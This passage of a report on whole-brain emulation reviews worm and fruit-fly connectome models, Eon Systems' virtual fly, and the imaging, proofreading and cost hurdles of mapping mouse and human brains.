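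*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity, and its neural activity from its body shape. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats them as independent of one another once the behaviour is known. This is sensible for predicting movement, but it leaves out the circuit that an emulation has to reproduce.

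A third approach leaves out the biology and learns directly from recordings. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on data from 284 worms. The best networks could predict activity for about 14 seconds (20 steps of 0.7 seconds). If the error keeps falling with more data as it has so far, predicting about two minutes (180 steps) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

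None of these models comes close to the worm's full range of behaviour, and even a wrong model can produce realistic movement. In 2026 Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained an additional network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that even a network of 300 neurons offers enough patterns for deep learning to produce realistic behaviour. The walking therefore came from the training and is almost no evidence of whether the brain model is right.

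Comparing a connectome with random wiring is a good check on whether its particular wiring matters. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output layer on a set of benchmark tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better. The worm did not evolve to solve those tasks, so this result does not show that its wiring is unimportant to the worm. When Creamer and colleagues tested the wiring on the worm's own neural responses, the real diagram clearly did better than random wiring.

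### A plan to measure the whole system

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure how the output of every neuron and muscle cell depends on its inputs. This would apply Koene's system identification to an entire animal. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time, so they could not see how a neuron combines several inputs. Haspel and colleagues would activate different combinations of neurons in a very large number of worms.

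It would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineer worms in which each neuron has a one in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch. Most worms would then have a few such neurons, and those with none would serve as controls.
2. Use tiny fluid channels to place ten worms at a time under a fast microscope.
3. Flash a light, record the responses and identify the neurons by their colours.
4. Preserve some of the worms and map both their wiring and their key molecules.
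5. Fit a machine learning model to each neuron, then join the models and connect them to a simulated body.

The researchers estimate that they need about 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recordings, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, so it would finish in just under two years. The estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated a worm neuron's response is. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, disturbing the neurons during recording reduced the error far more than recording for longer.

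Even if the plan succeeded completely, it would not quite reach the fourth rung. It covers crawling, feeding, egg-laying, defecation and mating, but not learning, which takes longer than the experiments allow.

### A conceptual hurdle or a shortage of money

Haspel and colleagues write of the earlier attempts that "Data was the limiting factor all along." For most of that period, more money alone could not have produced the data. Electrodes can record from only about three worm neurons at once. Optogenetics was first used in the worm in 2005, a much better family of activity indicators was developed between 2013 and 2015, and the colour code that identifies the neurons dates from 2021. With more money, Nemaload could have hired more people in 2012, but it would have had to invent some of these tools first.

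Since then, the shortage of money and staff has become a better explanation. Worms are cheap to keep, but OpenWorm is a decentralised collaboration, and most grants fund narrow questions about particular genes or neurons. Larson said in 2021 that the field needed something like an Allen Institute for the worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no such organisation exists, and the proposal to measure the whole nervous system has no public budget.

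There was also a conceptual hurdle. The 1986 wiring diagram could not show that neuropeptides carry signals within a second, or which connections tyramine affects, and neither could more maps of the same kind. Researchers had to stimulate living neurons to learn this, using tools from other fields. This supports the chain view's claim that a finished map may leave the most important questions open.

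But Creamer and colleagues made much better predictions with a simple equation and suitable data, so the worm does not show that emulation needs a deep theory of the brain. Much of the conceptual problem seems to have become an engineering one, at least for short responses in motionless worms. State changes and learning may be different. If a model fitted to tens of thousands of worms still fails when a worm is hungry or has just learned something, more measurements of the same kind will probably not be enough.

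## The fruit fly: from wiring diagram to partial model

The worm's wiring diagram predicted little until modellers could fit it to recordings from living animals. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, however, a brain model built from little more than a connectome correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This prediction is now the best evidence that a map of a dead brain can show how the living one worked, although it covers only a small part of what a fly does.

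### The FlyWire map

In October 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al.) presented the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Another team had already sliced and imaged the brain and publicly released the images. Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the images, traced the neurons with software and set up an online community, FlyWire, to correct the tracing. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. This proofreading took about 33 person-years.

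To check the result, the team proofread 826 neurons again. The original tracing scored 99.2% by volume, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly added pieces. But thick branches make up much of a neuron's volume, while most of its incoming synapses are on thin twigs that are easy to miss. Software detected roughly 130 million synapses. The team could attach the sending side to a proofread neuron for 94% of them but the receiving side for only 45%, so the map leaves out more than half of the brain's synapses.

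The wiring diagram is still useful despite tracing errors because connected fly neurons usually share several synapses. If the errors are random, a strong connection will lose some of its synapses but will rarely disappear from the diagram. Strong connections also largely agree with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, where the wiring varies a lot between individuals.

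The map omits gap junctions because the images are not sharp enough to show them. It also stops at the neck, where 1,303 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

As in the worm, the wiring alone does not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. That depends largely on the chemical transmitter, which even experts cannot reliably identify from electron microscope images of a fly. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to do it. They collected 356 cell types whose transmitters were known from earlier experiments, found the same cells in the images, and gave the network small cubes of image around their synapses. On neurons not used in training, the network identified the transmitter correctly at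 87% of synapses. Taking a majority vote of the predictions for each neuron's synapses gave the right transmitter for 94% of neurons. The network recognised only a third of the known serotonin cell types in FlyWire.

The classifier is a small example of the discovery optimists hope for, but it infers only one property, and biologists first had to determine that property for hundreds of cell types by other means.

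### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. Each neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire rule, in which the voltage drifts back toward its resting value when no signals arrive:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

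dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ ← gᵢ + wⱼᵢ whenever neuron j fires

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ is the input it is receiving. The voltage responds over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches other neurons 1.8 milliseconds after it fires.

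The connectome enters through the weights:

wⱼᵢ = sⱼ × nⱼᵢ × 0.275 millivolts

Here nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites and −1 if it inhibits. With these values, one spike arriving through ten synapses raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts, and the neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to cause that rise, so most neurons fire only when many spikes arrive close together.

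Every neuron has the same threshold, time constants and resting voltage, which the team took from earlier studies. The only number they adjusted was the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that starts feeding reaches about 80% of its maximum firing rate. This adjustment probably also compensates for some of the missing synapses. If every connection had lost half its synapses, for example, doubling the effect of each remaining one would restore each connection's original strength.

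The model assigns signs to connections more crudely, treating acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. It also treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitation, although they often act as neuromodulators. Some of the classifier's mistakes therefore don't change the sign, such as labeling a neuron that uses acetylcholine as one that uses dopamine. The treatment of glutamate matters more, because in flies glutamate can either excite or inhibit.

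### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a folding mouthpart with three segments. In the model, this works as follows:

1. The researchers make the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the mouthparts fire at a chosen rate, from 10 to 200 spikes a second.
2. The signal spreads through the brain's feeding region. At the lowest rate 45 neurons respond, and at the highest 455.
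3. It reaches premotor neurons, which connect to the motor neurons. One of the most important has the name Roundup. According to *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, an earlier study of living flies, the whole route involves three or four synapses in a row.
4. The motor neuron MN9 fires. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* found that MN9 lifts the largest segment, the rostrum, which is the first movement of the extension.

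MN9 responds more strongly on the side opposite the sugar. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which curve the proboscis toward the food.

As a control, the team shuffled the connection weights. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. This shows that the wiring matters, but the test is limited because the team had tuned the model to produce this response with the real wiring. A shuffled network might have needed a different value for the tuned parameter. Tests that played no part in the tuning provide better evidence.

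One such question is which neurons along the route matter. In the model, the team activated each sugar-responsive neuron in turn to see whether MN9 fired, then silenced each in turn while sugar was present. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight can activate MN9.

Some of the model's errors suggest what it is missing. A cell type called Phantom triggers the extension in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, so Phantom may work by releasing Roundup from inhibition. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, and a silent neuron has no activity to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in living flies but not in the model. When the researchers disrupted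 neuropeptide production in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so it probably signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

### How many predictions held

The largest test used flies in which light could activate one chosen cell type at a time. The team tested 106 cell types from the feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly lift its rostrum, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also made the fly lift its rostrum, though the model predicted that none would.

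The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most of them don't move the rostrum, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. More impressively, ten of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, and it found ten of the 14 types that do move the rostrum.

The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. This was surprising because biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to food with a little salt. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. When researchers activated the neurons with light, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water, but flies still responded to strong sugar water. However, the model predicts this inhibition only if it treats glutamate as inhibitory rather than excitatory.

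The team also tried the model on a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae when something touches them. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. Someone reading the wiring diagram would probably have expected both groups to activate it. Inhibitory neurons may block the second group, although nobody has tested that explanation in flies.

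Altogether, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. Without the test of 106 cell types, where most answers were negative, accuracy was 84%. Making each synapse 30% stronger or weaker reduced overall accuracy only to 88% or 85%, so the result does not depend on a precise choice of synapse strength.

Anatomy did much better here than in the worm, where Randi and colleagues found that it predicted neural responses poorly, partly because the fly test was easier. The fly model mostly had to predict whether a neuron would respond or a movement would occur, in two short circuits that biologists already understood well. The worm model had to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues consider their fly model's firing rates unlikely to be accurate, and expect it to do badly where neuromodulators or constant background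 inhibition are important.

### Adding a purpose to the wiring

When the wiring doesn't determine enough about how a circuit behaves, knowing what the circuit is for can help. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They combined maps of small pieces of it into a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They fixed the wiring, which left 734 unknown numbers for how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and how strong a synapse is between each pair of types. Without the wiring, there would have been more than a million unknowns.

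The team then trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. Afterwards they compared the model neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Some neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. This preference was known for 32 cell types, and the trained models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

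The model needed both the detailed wiring and the training. With the real wiring but random values instead of trained ones for the unknown numbers, the network predicted brightness preferences well but direction preferences poorly. Trained networks also did poorly when their wiring diagram showed only how cell types connect, not how individual cells do.

Wiring and task together did not always determine how a model neuron would respond. The team trained 50 networks. In some, one type of T4 neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, while in others it preferred downward motion. The upward group did slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316. A recording from that one cell type would show which group is correct, and also which networks model two of its input neurons correctly. A few well-chosen recordings might therefore make many others unnecessary.

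This is encouraging for efforts to emulate brains too large to record in full. But Lappalainen and colleagues could choose a suitable task only because biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. Nobody knows what most circuits in a mammal's brain do, as Ila Fiete pointed out, so there is no obvious task for training models of them. The result also gives some support to Hayworth, since knowing the circuit's purpose made the model more accurate.

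### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, combined both models with a simulated body in March 2026. In its video, the simulated fly follows taste cues toward slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, and starts to eat. Eon Systems describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. In each cycle, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, a few output neurons steer the body, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

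| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring and synapse counts | Measured in the FlyWire brain |
| Excitation or inhibition | Predicted from images |
| Behaviour of each neuron | One rule with the same values throughout |
| Vision | The trained motion-detection model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Link from senses to brain | Engineers chose the neurons and how strongly to activate them |
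| Link from brain to body | Engineers chose a few output neurons and set their effects by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | An existing model, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The brain model influences what the fly does, such as when it turns, grooms or feeds, but not how its legs move. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for a demonstration of a brain model controlling a body, but in a real fly much of the "engine" is part of the nervous system. More than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain, many working in groups, and circuits in the nerve cord turn those commands into steps. Eon's fly uses only a few of these neurons and replaces the circuits with trained software.

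The announcement was less careful than the technical post that followed. The version reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* credits the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and says the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant points out that the 95% figure does not appear in the paper by Shiu and colleagues. It may refer to the 101 correct answers out of 106. Either way, it measures the accuracy of the brain model without a body, not how closely the virtual fly matches a real one.

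Srinivas Turaga, who led the visual-system work with Jakob Macke, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. A fly's body also walked when connected to a worm's connectome, which supports his point. The Transmitter says Eon trained the connection between brain and body with reinforcement learning, but Eon says it set the connection by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is correct, the worm experiment is a less exact parallel, but the walking still comes from training rather than the connectome.

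The obvious test would be to shuffle the wiring of Eon's fly and see whether it still finds the banana, grooms and eats. Shiu and colleagues did this for the sugar circuit, but Eon has published no such test for the embodied fly. When The Decoder reported on the demonstration, Eon had released the code for the brain model but not the code that connects it to the body, so outsiders could not easily run the test. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

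### A map that includes the nerve cord

Researchers have now mapped part of what Eon's engineers had to improvise. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reported 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls this connectome the largest brain map to date. Making it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is slightly more labour per neuron than FlyWire's proofreading took, though the two figures may not cover the same work.

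With this map, a modeller can follow a signal from the brain through the nerve cord to the motor neurons that move the legs. The map still lacks the muscles, so the modeller must decide how much force each spike produces.

Within days, people had connected the map to the video games Doom, Minecraft, and Beat Saber, and to a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examines the demonstrations whose source code or details were available and concludes that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. Such a loop would require the game's images to activate the right sensory neurons, the signals to pass through the fly's own wiring, and the motor neurons to do roughly what they do in a fly.

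The demonstrations fail in different ways. The Beat Saber fly was trained heavily on one song, cannot play others and makes little use of what it sees, so it has mostly memorised a sequence. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and the connectome then matters as little as it did for the worm that walked with a fly's legs. Still others adjust the connectome itself until the score improves, after which it may no longer work like the fly's brain.

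Training can be a legitimate part of building such a model. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained their network, but they kept the measured wiring, adjusted only 734 numbers, and checked the result against real neurons. A game score doesn't show whether a model matches real neurons. Mineault welcomes the public interest and thinks real science may come of it, but considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

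### How the fly compares with Koene's forecast

In 2014, Koene estimated that a first draft of an emulated fly brain would arrive in 2029 to 2031 at the earliest. Whether the field is ahead of this estimate depends on what counts as a draft.

If a draft is a model of nearly the whole brain that gets some circuits right, Shiu and colleagues produced one in 2024, five years early. The model also comes close to meeting Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation. It has 127,400 neurons, 91% of the number in the finished map. That passes the 90% threshold in their main report but not the 95% threshold in the web edition. A new version based on the finished map would pass both. It is less clear whether the model distinguishes cell types, as the standard also requires, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

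On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the model looks less advanced. Even the third rung requires basic activity typical of the species. A real fly's brain is always active, but the model has no activity until someone stimulates it. The model is further from the fourth rung, the standard for success here. Shiu and colleagues tested it only on feeding and grooming, its connections never change, and it does not simulate hunger.

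Hunger might be fairly easy to add. Shiu and colleagues found earlier that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to, so a programmer could perhaps represent it by changing how strongly those cells respond. Learning is harder to add because the map does not contain the rules by which connections change.

Modellers got this far without the advances in recording that Koene's forecast depended on, because wiring and predicted neurotransmitters were enough to model simple reflexes. To reach the fourth rung by 2031, they would also need to model learning and changing internal states, which will probably require those advances.

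## What it would take to map a mammalian brain

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain at the level of synapses. A mouse's brain is 6,500 to more than 28,000 times larger than a fly's, depending on the estimate.

Researchers know what finished maps look like because they have made them for worms and flies. Mapping a mammal should therefore show how researchers overcome engineering hurdles when the goal is clear. Progress has been fast over the past twenty years, but each time researchers sped up the slowest step, another became the bottleneck.

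### Faster microscopes

Technicians used to cut the slices and move them into the electron microscope by hand. In 2004 Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann automated the work by putting the knife inside the microscope. Their machine photographs the top of a block of tissue, shaves off a layer tens of nanometres thick with a diamond blade, and photographs the new surface. The method spread to other sciences, but in 2015 mapping brain circuits still pushed the limits of its resolution, field of view and speed, according to Wanner, Kirschmann and Genoud's *Challenges of microtome‐based serial block‐face scanning electron microscopy in neuroscience*.

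The knife destroys each layer, so nobody can image it again. Other machines keep the slices. GridTape, for example, collects them on a tape that lets electrons through. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) report in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that it can gather more than 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area. Some microscopes now split their electron beam into as many as 91 beams that scan different spots at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty such microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years.

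### The analysis gap

The new microscopes produced images faster than anyone could trace the neurons in them. In 2013 the neuroscientist Moritz Helmstaedter called this the analysis gap. *Estimating neuronal connectivity from axonal and dendritic density fields* summarizes his review, reporting that electron microscopes already had the necessary resolution but that tracing took several times as long as imaging. In one early project, tracing by hand took around 11 hours per neuron.

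Tracing an axon is hard because one mistake can disconnect everything beyond it. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software has a chance p of losing the axon at each image, its chance of following the axon through N images is (1 − p)ᴺ. With one mistake per 100,000 images, the software would trace 61% of one-millimetre axons correctly but fewer than 1% of one-centimetre axons. Real mistakes cluster where the tissue or the images are poor, so these percentages are only rough estimates.

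Machine learning took over most of the tracing. Januszewski and Jain describe one of the main tools, the flood-filling network, which starts from a single point inside a neuron and works outward, identifying which neighbouring points belong to the same cell. People still had to correct the software's output, which was at first as laborious as tracing by hand, according to *RoboEM* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2024). Correction became more efficient when the software improved and people could concentrate on the doubtful places, but large datasets still needed enormous amounts of human labour.

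### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the way all its neurons fire. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to providing both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

Researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of an awake mouse as it watched video clips. Another laboratory then removed that piece of brain and cut it into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five automated microscopes spent about six months imaging 26,652 of the slices, which produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data. Software found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Problems during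 cutting and imaging still left the volume in two separate parts.

Imaging of this dataset had moved far ahead of proofreading. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully proofread only about 2% of its neurons. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, and many of its axons run far beyond a cubic millimetre.

### Reducing the proofreading

Manually proofreading a whole mouse brain with 2023 technology might have taken about 100,000 person-years, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*. That is roughly 200 million hours, or three hours per neuron. The earlier figure of 40 hours per neuron applies to cortical pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest to trace, so the 2.8 billion-hour total based on it greatly overstates the work.

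PATHFINDER reduces this labour by judging the shapes of whole neurons:

1. It divides the images into fragments of neurons.
2. It proposes different ways to join the fragments.
3. A neural network scores the shape that each join would produce. The network has learned from thousands of human-checked neurons how real ones branch and curve.
4. It rejects the joins that would produce an implausible neuron.

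PATHFINDER's gain in proofreading speed, up to 84 times, was measured on one set of high-quality images of mouse cortex. Schons puts its speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means hours of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Google's figures imply almost the same total. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) write in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons reduced its errors by 4.4%, and that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work shrinks in proportion to the errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years.

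Proofreading also produces training data that can make later human proofreading unnecessary. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's corrections to fly maps so that it could make similar corrections. On the male fly, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of the fly's connections that the map captures by only 1.3 percentage points, so the last errors may take a lot of work to remove. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) reports that a single model now matches human accuracy at mending broken neurons and spotting wrongly fused ones across several species. Its accuracy can fall on tissue unlike its training data, so mapping a new brain region may require new human examples.

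Even so, proofreading was still the slowest step in April 2026, according to Januszewski and Rieger.

### Enlarging the tissue

Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, but they cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets around this by swelling the tissue:

1. Technicians preserve a piece of brain and soak it in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue.
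2. They treat the tissue so that it no longer resists stretching.
3. They add water, and the gel swells, carrying the proteins with it.
4. They form another gel inside the first and expand the tissue again.

Expanding tissue 16-fold moves two structures that were 20 nanometres apart to 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to resolve them. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli and colleagues, 2025) used this method to trace all the neurons and their connections in small samples of mouse brain. A standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, which is within the range of times for electron microscopes.

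The team also used dyes to mark gap junctions and the proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. The marked gap junctions connected astrocytes (a type of glia), not neurons. The team then trained a neural network to predict the positions of some proteins from the structure alone, which could reduce the number of dyes a large project needs.

Size is the obvious drawback. A 16-fold expansion multiplies volume by 4,096, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would swell to two litres. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be over 3.5 metres long. Its volume would be more than 16 cubic metres. Technicians would have to cut it up, and the soft gel can tear or distort.

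### Giving each neuron a barcode

Tracing software has to follow a neuron continuously because a grey cross-section of one axon looks much like that of another. Barcodes would remove this requirement. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of small protein tags, which serves as its barcode (Payne, 2024, *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*). Technicians expand the tissue and stain it in several rounds to reveal the tags. If two fragments on opposite sides of a damaged area have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

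Eighteen tags, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. That is far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse, but neurons can share a barcode if they are far enough apart. Zanichelli and colleagues consider 25 tags in a human brain, which would give about 34 million barcodes, each shared by some 2,400 neurons. A neuron that connects to a few thousand others would have roughly a one in 10,000 chance of sharing its barcode with one of them. This would affect about 10 million of the brain's 80 billion neurons, and software could use their positions to tell many of them apart.

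If every neuron had a readable barcode, losing a few slices would no longer ruin a reconstruction, and people would have far fewer errors to correct. No other current method could remove so much of the difficulty at once. But E11 Bio's pilot covered only part of the mouse hippocampus. The best viruses for delivering genes through the bloodstream reach 5 to 20% of brain cells, and a barcode can look different at the far end of an axon than in the cell body.

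Only living cells can make the tags, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

### The price of a mouse map

Reconstructing a larval zebrafish neuron costs roughly $100. Rodent neurons cost far more, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole mouse brain for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to roughly $10 per neuron.

Payne breaks down Wellcome's 2023 estimate for a mouse by stage:

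| Stage | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 5 years |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

The lower figure for imaging comes from Schons, who says the whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but by these figures it is between 86% and 95%.

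In 2026, Schons wrote that PATHFINDER, barcodes and expansion microscopy had opened a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Payne had predicted in December 2024 that costs could fall at least a hundredfold within five years. Cutting Wellcome's total a hundredfold would give $80–220 million, a range that includes Schons's figure.

The $100 million works out at less than $1.50 per neuron. PATHFINDER alone probably can't bring the cost that low. At $10 an hour, a rate Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreaders, 7.4 million hours of proofreading would cost $74 million and leave little for anything else. At the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year implied by Wellcome's figures, the same work would cost $260–780 million. The forecast therefore depends on barcodes or better software removing most of the remaining work. Later in the same essay, Schons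 expects the first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, even with proofreading almost fully automated. That seems more realistic, but it is still far below Wellcome's estimate of billions.

Payne's schedule is also demanding. E11 Bio aims to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume it images about tenfold every year. Five years at that rate would multiply the volume by 100,000, so E11 Bio would have to start with about 0.005 cubic millimetres to reach a whole mouse brain.

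Publicly funded projects are moving more slowly. According to Schons, a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Researchers may finish mapping the brain of another vertebrate, the larval zebrafish, sooner. Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that a fully proofread map was on its way, and that their team had released a preliminary dataset combining the wiring and activity of a single fish.

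### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, about 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. Collins and colleagues calculated how long one electron microscope would take to image each brain, for each of three published systems. The last two columns extend their figures to a ten-year project to image a human brain.

| System | Mouse brain, one microscope | Human brain, one microscope | Microscopes for a human brain in ten years | Purchase price |
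|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission microscope (2020) | 1,500 years | 3.6 million years | 360,000 | $90 billion |
| 61-beam scanning microscope (2024) | 438 years | 1.05 million years | 105,000 | $420 billion |
| Beam-deflection microscope (2024, projected speed) | 140 years | 333,000 years | 33,000 | $17 billion |

The beam-deflection microscope is faster because it steers its beam across nine areas before it has to move the sample. The estimates rest on several assumptions:

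- Microscopes do not get faster or cheaper during the project.
- Technicians prepare the tissue with little damage or loss.
- The size of the voxels is a fair guide to how much detail the images show.
- Microscopes are the only expense. Maintenance over three to five years costs about as much as the instrument, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which would add $33–56 billion to the cheapest option over ten years.

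X-ray imaging is faster but does not yet show enough detail. An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, at which one beamline running continuously would cover a human brain in a little over two years. SYNAPSE's target resolution of 300 nanometres would reveal cells and long-distance connections but not synapses.

The amount of data depends heavily on resolution. Collins and colleagues assume voxels 18 nanometres wide and one byte for each, which gives 86 petabytes for a mouse brain and 206 exabytes (206,000 petabytes) for a human brain. At 2023 prices, hard disks for the human data would cost $2.3 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 10-nanometre voxels and two bytes for each, which gives 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human brain. The disks would cost $22–31 billion, and one brain would fill at least an eighth of the world's digital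 storage. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without noticeably harming the tracing, which could reduce even the larger estimate to about 22 exabytes. Compression would also have to preserve any other details that an emulation turns out to need.

Moving the data looks manageable. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, whereas experiments at CERN's particle collider produce roughly 8,000 terabits per second of raw data and filter out most of it immediately.

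Proofreading does not scale so well. At PATHFINDER's current speed, a human brain would take about 9 million person-years, so the work would have to become almost completely automatic, as Schons assumes it will. He multiplies the cost of mapping a mouse brain by 1,000 and estimates about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one, with microscopes and storage at today's prices. But a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the same method could easily give several hundred billion dollars. Mass production and better microscopes would lower the cost, but nobody knows by how much.

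### What does not exist yet

| Missing capability | Best result so far | Kind of hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving and staining a whole human brain | Stains that penetrate a whole mouse brain evenly | Engineering |
| Cutting a whole brain without losing tissue | A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, in two parts | Engineering |
| Automatic tracing with almost no errors | Up to 84 times faster proofreading of mouse cortex | Engineering |
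| Molecular labels across a whole brain | A few kinds of protein in tiny samples | Engineering and conceptual |

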